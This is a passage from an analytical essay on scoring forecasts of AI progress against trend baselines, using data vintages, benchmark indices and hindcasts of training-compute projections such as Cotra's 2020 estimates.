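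y_t − y_{t−1} = μ + v_t + θv_{t−1}

Here v_t is the new shock and θ is the fraction of last year's shock that recurs this year. A θ of 0.63 matched the errors across all 20 lead times. Direct estimates of θ from the separate series averaged only about 0.25, so the higher value may also compensate for other faults in the model.

Carried-over shocks matter more for error bars than for the baseline. Adjusting the forecasts for them reduced the error by only a few percent, even one year ahead. They also barely change the skill available from knowing the drift. With θ at 0.63, a five-year window and a five-year lead time, that skill falls from 0.50 to about 0.47 for a forecaster who doesn't use the latest shock. But the simple formula makes the range around the baseline too narrow.

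Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors fell as they lengthened the window to 16 years, roughly as expected if each technology's drift is constant. For a forecast ten years ahead, the simple formula implies that going from a four-year to a sixteen-year window cuts the squared error by about half. Results were similar with windows of up to 35 years, though only five technologies had records that long. This is good evidence that older data improves the forecast, at least for these technologies.

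At long lead times, costs fell a little more slowly than the forecasts predicted. This optimistic bias wasn't statistically significant up to 11 years ahead. There was some evidence of it beyond that, based on fewer technologies and forecasts.

Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. A straight-line fit across the 53 technologies gives K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly rate of improvement), where K is the typical yearly shock and both quantities are in natural logarithms. The fit accounts for 87% of the variation in K. Milk improved by about 2% a year, with yearly shocks of about 2%. Transistor costs had a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24, and the cost of DNA sequencing had a drift of −0.84 and a K of 0.83. For a technology whose cost halves every year, the fit implies a typical shock of a factor of 1.7. Large raw errors are therefore normal in fast-moving fields, and it would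 be unfair to judge AI forecasts by the size of error expected for milk. A skill score corrects for this because the same shocks affect the baseline's errors.

When errors from several series are pooled, the most volatile series can dominate the average. To prevent this, Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the volatility estimated from the same window. This correction is noisy when the window is short. With five changes in the window, errors in the estimated volatility alone double the expected value of the normalised squared error.

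### Did breaks in the trend ruin the forecasts?

Several of the cost series contain clear structural breaks, which Farmer and Lafond did not try to model or remove, so the errors they report include the effects of those breaks. They conclude that breaks happen but are "not so large and so common" as to destroy the ability to forecast.

The evidence for that claim is strong as an average over many technologies, but it is weaker support for trusting the trend in any one technology. The selection of the data also favored the trend. Farmer and Lafond tested each technology's full record for improvement and dropped the 13 that failed, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, whose costs had risen. A forecaster partway through those records couldn't have known which technologies to drop. Anyone who studies AI today because it has grown so fast makes a similar selection.

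They warn in their appendix that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth. For example, a forecast of nuclear power made in 1980 from past production would have been far too high. Training compute is arguably closer to a production series than to a unit cost, because it depends on how much companies spend as well as on the price of computing.

### Experience curves as a rival baseline

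A trend in time isn't the only simple rule. Since the 1930s, engineers have observed that a product's unit cost tends to fall by a constant percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. This relationship is called an experience curve, or Wright's law. If x is the logarithm of cumulative production, the forecast is

ŷ_{t+τ} = y_t + ω̂(x_{t+τ} − x_t)

where ω is the percentage change in cost for each one percent of extra experience. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested this against the random walk with drift on 51 technologies, nearly all of them from the earlier set of 53. The experience curve was only slightly more accurate. It also had a large advantage, because the test gave it the actual future production, which no forecaster would have known.

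The gain is small because cumulative production, as a running total, smooths out the ups and downs of yearly output and usually grows at a nearly constant rate. If it grows by r a year, the experience curve predicts that costs will change by ωr a year, which is also a trend in time. For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues estimated ωr at −0.1209 and the ordinary drift at −0.1213. Nagy and colleagues had also found that the two methods performed about equally well across 62 technologies using fitted lines, with the experience curve slightly ahead. These two larger comparisons don't support an earlier study by Alberth, which found experience curves vastly better than a time trend.

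The two baselines give different forecasts when production speeds up or slows down. If it speeds up, the experience-curve forecast also becomes less certain. The error formula of Lafond and colleagues multiplies the drift term τ²/m by roughly the square of the ratio of future to past growth in experience. If experience grows twice as fast as before, that term roughly quadruples.

An equivalent for AI would predict capability from training compute. It would give almost the same forecasts as a time trend while compute grows steadily, and it could be the better baseline if that growth changed. It would be a fair baseline only if it used a forecast of compute made at the time.

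### Damped trends and blends

Business forecasters often distrust trends. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, proposed a method that reduces the predicted growth a little more each period:

ŷ_{t+τ} = level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^τ) × trend

The level and trend are smoothed estimates that give more weight to recent data. The damping parameter φ is normally between 0 and 1. The trend continues in full at φ = 1, the forecast is no change at φ = 0, and it gradually levels off for values in between. With φ = 0.9 and fourfold yearly growth, the predicted increase over five years is about 166-fold, compared with 1,024-fold without damping.

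On 1,001 economic, business and demographic series, damping reduced the average error from 18.1% to 16.2%. The advantage was largest at long lead times, where undamped trends often overshot. Gardner's *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (2015) recommends the method as a general benchmark. When Gardner and McKenzie fitted it to another 3,003 series, the best fit included some damping in 84% of them.

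This evidence may not justify damping every baseline, because most of those series are unlike AI. Only 181 of the first 1,001 were yearly, and in a smaller sample Gardner and McKenzie found that most yearly series had strong trends. The fitting procedure damped only about a fifth of the yearly series, and accuracy was about the same as without damping. Gardner also acknowledges that damping can make growth forecasts too low when the trend is strong.

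Too much damping makes the baseline easy to beat. In the earlier example, training compute had been growing fourfold a year and then grew 25-fold in two years. Forecaster B predicted 10-fold growth and scored −3.2 against the full trend. A damped trend with φ = 0.9 would have predicted 10.7-fold growth, and B's score would rise to about −0.17 only because this baseline is less accurate.

Blending the trend with a no-change forecast is a more transparent way to be cautious. Murphy's 1992 paper *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* gives the general argument for blending. Forecasters broadly agree that the reference should be the most accurate naive method. The best blend is more accurate than either of its parts, so it should be the reference, even though this lowers every forecast's skill score. Murphy wrote about weather, but the argument also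 applies to trends.

Give the trend a weight of k and no change a weight of 1 − k. The forecast becomes y_t + kμ̂τ, which is the random walk with a smaller drift. Its expected squared error in the yearly growth rate is (1 − k)²μ² + k²K²/m. The first part comes from shrinking the true drift, and the second from noise in the estimate. The sum is smallest at

k = μ² / (μ² + K²/m)

With a five-year window and Farmer and Lafond's reported drifts and volatilities, k is 0.96 for transistors, 0.69 for solar panels and 0.24 for primary aluminium. Blending therefore helps a lot with slow, erratic growth but very little with fast, fairly steady growth. Because the true μ and K are unknown in practice, a forecaster would have to estimate k from earlier forecasts of the same or similar series.

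The formula may also explain the puzzling success of a procedure called the Theta method in a large forecasting competition. *Unmasking the Theta method* (Hyndman and Billah, 2001) showed that the procedure is just a smoothed level plus a constant drift, and Gardner notes that this drift is half the slope of a fitted line. Halving the slope is sensible across thousands of noisy business series, but it would have been a very poor choice for transistors.

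### Rules for choosing

A forecaster should have been able to calculate the baseline on the day of the forecast. This rules out an experience curve that uses production figures from after that date, and a drift estimated from the whole record. One objection is that the method itself may have been chosen with hindsight, as Annan argued about the warming trend in 1988. Testing the candidate methods on data available at the time, as Hargreaves and Annan did, answers this objection. A trend baseline for AI is easier to defend against it, because people had been extrapolating exponential progress in computing for decades.

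Among the baselines that pass, the scorer should use the most accurate simple one, as Murphy argued. But "simple" has no clear limit, and someone who tries fifty combinations of window, damping and blend will find one that did well on past data by luck. More complicated rules can also do worse on new data. Nagy and colleagues dropped one formula that combined time and experience because it fitted the past well but forecast badly. Keeping the list of candidates short avoids most of this problem. For a fast-growing series, a sensible starting point is a random walk with drift, estimated over the longest window of consistent data, with a fitted line and a damped trend as alternatives. Whichever candidate is chosen, also publishing the score against the plain random walk would help readers compare studies.

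The choice of window should be final before anyone sees the outcomes. Otherwise critics and forecasters can each pick the window that gives the score they want. Only the procedure has to be fixed, so the baseline can still adapt when growth rates change. The drift can be updated with every new observation, and the procedure can state in advance when to shorten the window. Hindcasts can't fully meet the requirement to choose before seeing the outcomes, so the best substitute is to report the score for every reasonable window and distrust any conclusion that holds for only one of them.

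## Which choices about AI data have to be fixed before scoring?

Along with the estimation window, whoever scores an AI forecast has to fix the scale for measuring progress, the set of models that count and the version of the data before seeing the outcomes. Any of these choices can make the same forecast look better or worse.

### Percentages and the logistic scale

A straight-line trend in benchmark scores fails near both the bottom and the top of the scale. New benchmarks are usually too hard for current models, so scores start near zero, rise quickly and then flatten out.

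The usual remedy is the logistic transformation, which replaces a score p, written as a fraction, with its log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The table shows an imaginary benchmark whose log odds rise by 1.5 every year. Each straight-line forecast adds the previous year's gain to the previous year's score.

| Year | Log odds | Score | Straight-line forecast | Forecast error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
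| 1 | −3.0 | 4.7% | | |
| 2 | −1.5 | 18.2% | | |
| 3 | 0 | 50.0% | 31.7% | −18.3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 81.8% | 81.8% | 0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 95.3% | 113.5% | +18.3 |

Although the pace of progress never changed, the straight line was 18 points too low in year 3 and 18 points too high in year 5. A trend in the log odds matches all three years. A forecaster compared against the straight line could get a high skill score in year 5 just by knowing that benchmark scores can't pass 100%.

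Scores of exactly 0% and 100% have no finite log odds, and converting to log odds magnifies small differences near those extremes. Going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to the log odds, compared with 0.04 for going from 50% to 51%. Near the extremes, luck on a few questions can therefore look like a big advance.

The real limits on a benchmark score may also be narrower than 0% to 100%. Random guessing gets 25% on four-option questions, and faulty questions can lower the highest possible score. Epoch AI reports an error rate of 43% for Tiers 1–3 of the first version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. If no model can get a faulty problem right, the highest possible score is 57%, and a raw score of 50% is 88% of that maximum. Epoch AI rescales scores to account for both guessing and known errors before using them.

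### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

To join benchmarks of different difficulty into one index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. σ is the inverse of the log-odds function, so it turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, which makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common.

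The paper fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three or fewer scores. The fit didn't use release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't build in a trend. A shifted or stretched scale would fit the data equally well, so the paper fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1.

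On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extrapolating this trend gives a persistence forecast of about 4.4 units by October 2028, which anyone will be able to score. The public ECI uses a different scale, so its recent gain of about 14 points a year isn't comparable with 0.55. Epoch AI also periodically updates the data used to calculate the public ECI.

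The choice of units doesn't affect a skill score, because doubling every number on the scale quadruples both mean squared errors and the factor cancels. Stretching the scale unevenly can change the score, because a trend that was straight may become curved. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of the ECI's intervals. It compares them to IQ intervals, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain as going from 85 to 100.

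Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal amounts of progress either, even though measuring it in minutes makes it seem safer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

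The leading models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour. A drift estimated over that period may be too high for later years. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but a scorer could check whether a forecast still shows skill on their difficulty scale.

### Which models count

A trend in "the best AI models" needs a rule for choosing them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried four. One kept only models that beat every earlier release. Another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the record-setters into a daily series, either by holding the best score flat until the next record or by drawing a straight line between records. The report's broad conclusions were the same under all four rules. If every release were included, small,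 cheap models would pull the average down, and the trend would no longer track the best models.

More frequent releases can look like faster progress. Suppose the best model inside the labs improves by a steady 10 points a year, and the labs release it once a year, on 1 January. The best public model averages 0 points in the first year and 10 in the second. In the third year the labs start releasing every two months, and the average is 24.2. The yearly gain rises from 10 to 14.2, although research hasn't sped up. The gain falls back to 10 the next year, so a baseline that extended the 14.2-point gain would be too high. Drawing straight lines between the releases would have avoided the problem.

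Release frequency also affects how much each period counts. If two releases set records in one year and ten do in the next, an average over those releases gives the second year five sixths of the weight, while an average over days weights both years equally.

Luck helps decide which models set records, so the record tends to rise as more models of similar capability are tested, even without progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places the top ten models within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress. If measurement errors are normally distributed, the best score among equally capable models is on average 0.56 standard deviations above their true level with two models and 1.54 with ten.

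This is less of a problem for a list of flagship releases, but such a list can leave out strong models. Epoch AI's three-company rule excludes xAI's Grok 4, which tied with o3 on the Rosetta Stone scale. METR also warns that its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models, and names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. Anyone forecasting "the longest time horizon" should specify whether that means the longest METR has published.

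### Data that change after the forecast

A data vintage is the data as they stood on a given date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) documents how much the data can change between vintages. METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, corrected or removed some old ones, and remeasured 14 of its 33 models.

| Model | Old time horizon (minutes) | New time horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
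| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's time horizon is 16 times that of the November 2023 GPT-4 in METR's old data and 59 times in its new data. Although the new estimates mostly lie within the old confidence intervals, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This raises yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold, which changes a two-year forecast by a factor of 2.2. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had to reuse its old estimates for models from before 2023.

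Mixing data vintages can make a perfect forecast look wrong. Suppose a forecast started from GPT-5's old figure of 138 minutes and predicted that the horizon would double to 276. If it did double, the horizon would be 428 minutes in the new data, and the forecast would look too low by a factor of 1.55. The scorer can fix this by comparing predicted growth with measured growth from GPT-5, using the same task set to measure the starting and ending horizons. That doesn't help when the revision changes the past growth rate. In that case, the baseline should use the rate available on the day of the forecast.

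METR revised its estimates again in March 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that correcting a curve-fitting mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Other reasonable curves would lower them by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about 7, a difference of roughly three months of growth at the recent rate.

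The same analysis shows that the highest estimates are fragile. A model's time horizon can fall when it does better on easy tasks. When METR treated Opus 4.6 as having succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This can happen because failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve can cross 50% at a longer task length.

Training compute has vintages too, because developers often don't publish it and outsiders revise their estimates as they learn more.

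A hindcast from 2024 that uses today's version of an index can contain information from later years, even if nobody has changed an old benchmark score. The ECI fits all its data together, so a model's value can shift when its own data have not, as Epoch AI points out. For example, if every model from 2024 scores below 3% on a mathematics benchmark, those scores are too low to show much about how hard the benchmark is. Once later models reach 40%, the estimates of its difficulty and slope improve, and the 2024 models' estimated capabilities change as well.

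*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extrapolated the trend from the start of September 2024 and found that this slightly underestimated the following year's progress. The main text doesn't mention refitting the index without the later models, so the test may not be a clean hindcast. A clean hindcast would refit the index for every forecast date, put the fits on a common scale, and use each score only from the day it became public. METR plots models by release date, but an evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks and publication can come much later.

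A series can also stop being useful before a forecast's target date. Nguyen and Fithian describe METR's chart as ending with Claude Mythos in May 2026. Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, but METR can reliably measure only up to 16 hours. Forecasters should say in advance what will replace a series if it ends.

### Benchmarks chosen because models fail them

Benchmark builders often look for tasks that current models can't do. Kwa and colleagues note that the builders of HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam filtered out problems that the best language models of the time could solve. This filtering can create an appearance of progress. For example, if a model has a 30% chance of solving each candidate problem and the builder keeps only the problems it fails on one attempt, its official score is 0%. On a second attempt it would score about 30%, and so would a new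 model of the same ability, so the chart would show a jump of about 30 points.

Researchers also stop using benchmarks when models do well on them or their faults become clear. SWE-bench Verified consists of programming problems from large open-source projects. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons on it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspected the benchmark's time estimates were too low for the easier problems.

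In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful test. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. Forecasts of the benchmark's score for the end of 2026 therefore no longer had a reliable outcome to be scored against.

Retiring benchmarks can also bias a pooled skill score. The benchmarks on which models improve fastest tend to be retired first, so they provide few outcomes at long lead times. The remaining forecasts are disproportionately about slow-moving benchmarks, which favors forecasters who predicted a slowdown. Keeping old benchmarks in an index helps, but the index still depends on which benchmarks its builders selected. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the models being tested shape the benchmarks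 so much that the 2024 speed-up in both the ECI and time horizons could be a shared measurement error. One way to investigate this is to refit the index using only benchmarks older than the models being scored.

### How many independent tests are there?

Kwa and colleagues' trend from 2019 to 2025 is based on 12 frontier models. METR's first hint of a speed-up in 2024 was based on only six data points, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. Running each model more often measures that model more precisely but doesn't add models to the trend.

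Making more forecasts doesn't help much either, because their test periods overlap. Two one-year forecasts made a month apart share 11 of the 12 months each one predicts. If monthly shocks are independent and the drift is known, their errors have a correlation of 0.92. Four years of outcomes contain only four non-overlapping one-year tests, even if the scorer makes a new forecast every day.

The bootstrap is one way to put an interval on a skill score. The scorer draws test periods at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data, then recalculates the score and repeats the process many times. Here are four imaginary one-year tests.

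| Test | Baseline's squared log error | Forecast's squared log error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The skill score is 1 − 0.40/0.80 = 0.50. Resampling the four tests with replacement gives 256 possible ordered draws, and the middle 95% of their scores run from 0.00 to 0.71. So a forecast that halved the baseline's squared error may have no skill. Without test 1, the score would fall to 0.25. Four tests are too few for a reliable bootstrap, so the interval is probably too narrow.

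The interval should include measurement error too. If a task set happens to contain easy tasks, every model's time horizon will be too long, so the models' errors are correlated. A bootstrap can preserve this correlation by drawing a random set of tasks, recalculating all the models' horizons from that set, and then scoring the forecasts. This still leaves out errors in the human completion times. ErnestScribbler found that including them widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. The growth rate could also be wrong if more skilled people did the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

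### Trying many versions and reporting one

Every choice so far multiplies the number of scores someone could report. Epoch AI compared eight trend curves using four ways of preparing the data and five lead times, which makes 160 combinations for each capability measure. It limited its freedom to choose among them by picking the six-month lead time in advance. It also checked whether the best curve stayed best after dropping individual observations or blocks of data, though it describes this technique as approximate and not a formal test.

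Suppose 20 forecasting methods have no real skill, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to beat the baseline significantly. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one appears to succeed is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The best score is also inflated. If luck alone gives each method a roughly normal skill score with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the best of the 20 will average about 0.56. Real methods share data and often make similar forecasts, so the inflation is usually smaller. In a self-published book, *The Validation Crisis*, Saks (2026) proposes widening forecast intervals to allow for choosing the best of many methods. In one case, Saks predicted a widening factor of at least 2.3, but it came to 1.285.

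Trying several baselines and reporting the one the forecast beats most easily also inflates the skill score. If the scorer publishes the full list of methods and baselines tried, readers can see how much choice there was. The scorer can also run the whole search on simulated series in which no method has any skill. If the best score there is often 0.5, a best score of 0.5 on the real data is weak evidence of skill.

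## How would past forecasts of AI training compute have scored?

The score of a training-compute forecast depends mostly on how many years of history go into the baseline. Almost any sensible forecast would have beaten a baseline that extended the recent trend from 2018 or 2021. In 2018 that trend was a doubling every few months, and extending it to 2025 gives a figure about 50,000 times too high. By 2021 it was nearly flat, and extending it gives a figure hundreds of times too low.

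### The 2018 trend extended for five years

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (better known as "AI and Compute"), a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated the computation used to train 15 AI systems. The largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 and the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold a year.

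Epoch AI's estimates for later years run from fourfold to sixfold. If growth was really 4.5-fold a year, extending the 2018 trend for five years gives

predicted growth = 2^(60/3.4) ≈ 205,000

actual growth = 4.5^5 ≈ 1,850

so the forecast is about 111 times too high, or two orders of magnitude. With fourfold growth it would be 200 times too high, and with sixfold growth 26 times. Small corrections to the past rate matter too. OpenAI first published a doubling time of 3.5 months, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) still quotes. Changing 3.5 to 3.4 raises the five-year forecast by a factor of 1.4.

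Amodei and Hernandez didn't make this forecast. They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, but they also wrote that past trends couldn't show how long it would last. Their figures suggest it couldn't last five years. They put the hardware for the largest runs at a few million dollars. Multiplying $5 million by 205,000, the trend's growth over five years, gives about $1 trillion, which was their figure for the world's yearly hardware budget.

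Chips were getting cheaper, but too slowly to sustain the growth in training compute. *On AI and Compute* credits Ryan Carey, who wrote *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), with the point that the compute a dollar could buy was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute in the largest runs. Even with chips improving at those rates, a single run on that trend in 2023 would have needed roughly $50 billion to $380 billion of hardware. A forecaster in 2018 could have predicted a slowdown from this calculation alone.

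Predicting a slowdown would have earned a high score against the short-window trend. In the next table, every forecaster expects growth to fall below 11.5-fold a year, and the outcome is again 4.5-fold a year for five years. The ten-year window gives 4.2-fold growth a year, because it combines the 18.2 doublings from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero with five earlier years in which compute doubled about every two years. The longest window starts with the perceptron in 1959 and gives 1.7-fold growth a year.

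| Predicted growth a year | Forecast divided by outcome | Skill, five-year window | Skill, ten-year window | Skill, window since 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 18 | 0.63 | −67 | 0.65 |
| 6-fold | 4.2 | 0.91 | −16 | 0.91 |
| 3-fold | 0.13 | 0.81 | −33 | 0.83 |
| 2-fold | 0.017 | 0.26 | −133 | 0.30 |

A forecast that compute would double each year was wrong by a factor of 58, yet it still has positive skill against the five-year window. Any forecast of annual growth between 1.8-fold and 11.5-fold beats that baseline. All four forecasters score very poorly against the ten-year window, because that baseline misses the outcome by a factor of only 1.4.

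The ten-year baseline did well partly by luck, because it averages a slow period and a fast one, and the average happened to be close to the growth that followed. Someone following the rule of using the longest stretch of consistent data would have started in 2012, when growth had plainly changed, and would have got the bad baseline. OpenAI added the pre-2012 data only in 2019, though a forecaster in 2018 could have assumed Moore's law for those years and got nearly the same rate. Still, Farmer and Lafond found that longer windows forecast technology costs better even when the data contained breaks, so a ten-year window would have been defensible in 2018. But using more data doesn't always help, since the longest window here does no better than the shortest.

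### The trend as known in 2021 and 2022

Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs stalled almost as soon as OpenAI had described it. In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with around ten in the three years before. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero.

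*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) then divided the history of 123 notable systems into three periods. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 21 months. From 2010, it doubled about every six months. In late 2015 a separate group of very large models appeared, starting with AlphaGo, and their compute doubled about every ten months. According to the paper, both earlier estimates came from small samples that mixed these very large models with ordinary ones.

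Sevilla and colleagues picked out the very large models by eye and set the numerical threshold afterwards, and they say they aren't confident in the distinction. A forecaster in 2022 therefore had at least two trends to choose from, and they give very different forecasts. The next table extends each trend to July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, trained with an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Trend and year of publication | Starting point (FLOP) | Doubling time | Forecast for July 2025 (FLOP) | Forecast divided by outcome |
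|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest runs, 2012–2017 (2018) | 1.5 × 10^23 | 3.4 months | 2.6 × 10^31 | 50,000 |
| Largest runs, 2018–2021 (2021) | 2.2 × 10^23 | 36 months | 6 × 10^23 | 0.001 |
| Very large models since 2015 (2022) | 8 × 10^23 | 9.9 months | 1.4 × 10^25 | 0.03 |
| All models since 2010 (2022) | 1 × 10^24 | 5.6 months | 1.6 × 10^26 | 0.3 |

The first starting point is OpenAI's estimate for AlexNet, about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, multiplied by 300,000. The second is 1.5 times the first. The third and fourth are the 2022 endpoints of the trend lines that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to the very large models and the record-setting models, respectively.

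The twelve-year trend did best by a wide margin, with a skill score of 0.90 against the trend in very large models. This again favours long windows, but the forecast is a slightly odd combination of the growth rate for all notable models and the starting level of the largest. All four forecasts are also scored against the same estimate for Grok 4, so if that estimate is wrong, every ratio in the last column changes by the same factor.

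The 2018 forecast looks so much worse here than in the simplified example because AlphaGo Zero was an outlier. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to the record-setting models after 2015, removing AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master raised the share of variation that the line explains from 66% to 93%. A random walk with drift carries all of AlphaGo Zero's excess above the trend forward.

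A fitted trend line is less affected by AlphaGo Zero's unusually high compute than a random-walk forecast that starts from that model. Lyzhov estimated that an experiment in early 2021 would have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute to stay on OpenAI's trend. The random walk gives about 3,500 times GPT-3's compute, so Lyzhov's line presumably passed well below AlphaGo Zero. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Extended to that date, the random walk is roughly 4,000 times too high and Lyzhov's line about 120 times too high.

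This weakens the earlier argument for using a random walk for training compute, which was that a larger computing cluster stays in use. DeepMind's cluster may well have stayed in use after AlphaGo Zero, but for years hardly anyone chose to train a model with more compute than AlphaGo Zero had used.

### Cotra's projection for 2025

The best archived projection to score comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which estimated when AI might transform the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Hadshar (2023) reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. Cotra also assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP by then. Multiplying the two gives 4 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly below the estimate for Grok 4.

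The baselines below all start from GPT-3 in May 2020 and run to July 2025.

| Baseline available in 2020 | Forecast (FLOP) | Forecast divided by outcome | Cotra's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling | 7 × 10^28 | 140 | 0.998 |
| Growth from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 | 5 × 10^23 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Ten-year window | 2.8 × 10^26 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

Cotra beat all three, which is impressive for a five-year forecast in a field where the published trends disagreed so much. The first two scores are weak evidence of skill because those baselines were so poor. The 0.84 is more interesting, but it depends on the estimate of Grok 4's training compute. If Grok 4 used less than 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the ten-year trend was closer and Cotra's skill is negative. OpenAI aimed only to get its compute estimates right within a factor of two or three, and estimates for models whose developers disclose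 little are unlikely to be much better.

Two errors in Cotra's forecast also seem to have cancelled, as they did in Mitchell's 1970 temperature projection. In a discussion under *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), one participant cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train. If Grok 4 cost about the same, Cotra's figure for spending was 2.5 times too high and her figure for compute per dollar was about three times too low.

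According to Hadshar, Cotra had raised the second figure to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar for 2025 by 2022, to allow for a better reference chip, the discounts that large companies get, and more efficient use of the hardware. With the original $1 billion budget, the revised figure would have made the projection 7.6 times too high and cut its skill against the ten-year window to about −12. Cotra never forecast this combination, having also become less confident in a $1 billion run by 2025. But the calculation shows that improving one input can make a score much worse if the score was good only because errors in the inputs happened to offset each other.

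The spending forecasts show a similar pattern. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* gives Cotra's interim forecasts as $20 million for the end of 2020 and $80 million for the end of 2021. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train, and Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 in 2022 cost about $50 million. Cotra's forecast was more than four times too high at the start and still 2.5 times too high in 2025, so the projected growth was, if anything, a little slow.

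Nobody outside the companies can determine the true outcome, because Cotra's forecast covered unreleased models. She expected those to cost two to eight times as much as the largest published ones. If the same ratio held for compute in 2025, the largest run used between 1 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^27 FLOP, and the projection was 2.5 to 10 times too low.

A second archived projection covers only cost. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* started from the most expensive training run known to its author, Minerva at $3.27 million, and found that costs had been growing about threefold a year. Extending that trend for three years gives roughly $97 million in 2025. The author's best guess was $380 million, with a 90% interval from $55 million to $1.5 billion.

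If $400 million is the right outcome, the best guess has a skill score above 0.99. The author expected costs to grow more slowly than the trend, but did well by judging that the known costs were too low a starting point. A persistence baseline can't make that correction. This counts as skill, though with one outcome and such a wide interval, luck could have played a large part.

### Training compute since 2025

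This test is getting harder to run. According to Epoch AI, the first model in its data to pass 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3 in February 2025. Extrapolation suggested about 30 such models by the start of 2027, but outsiders can count only models whose compute they can estimate. If the largest training run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. If no known model reaches that, growth may have slowed, or developers may have stopped publishing enough information. A scorer who assumes that growth slowed would reward forecasts of a slowdown that may not have happened.

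The meaning of "training compute" has also shifted. Most of a language model's training compute used to go into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, but reinforcement learning now takes a growing share. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably didn't use a much better pretrained model, which suggests that OpenAI expected more from extra reinforcement learning than from extra pretraining.

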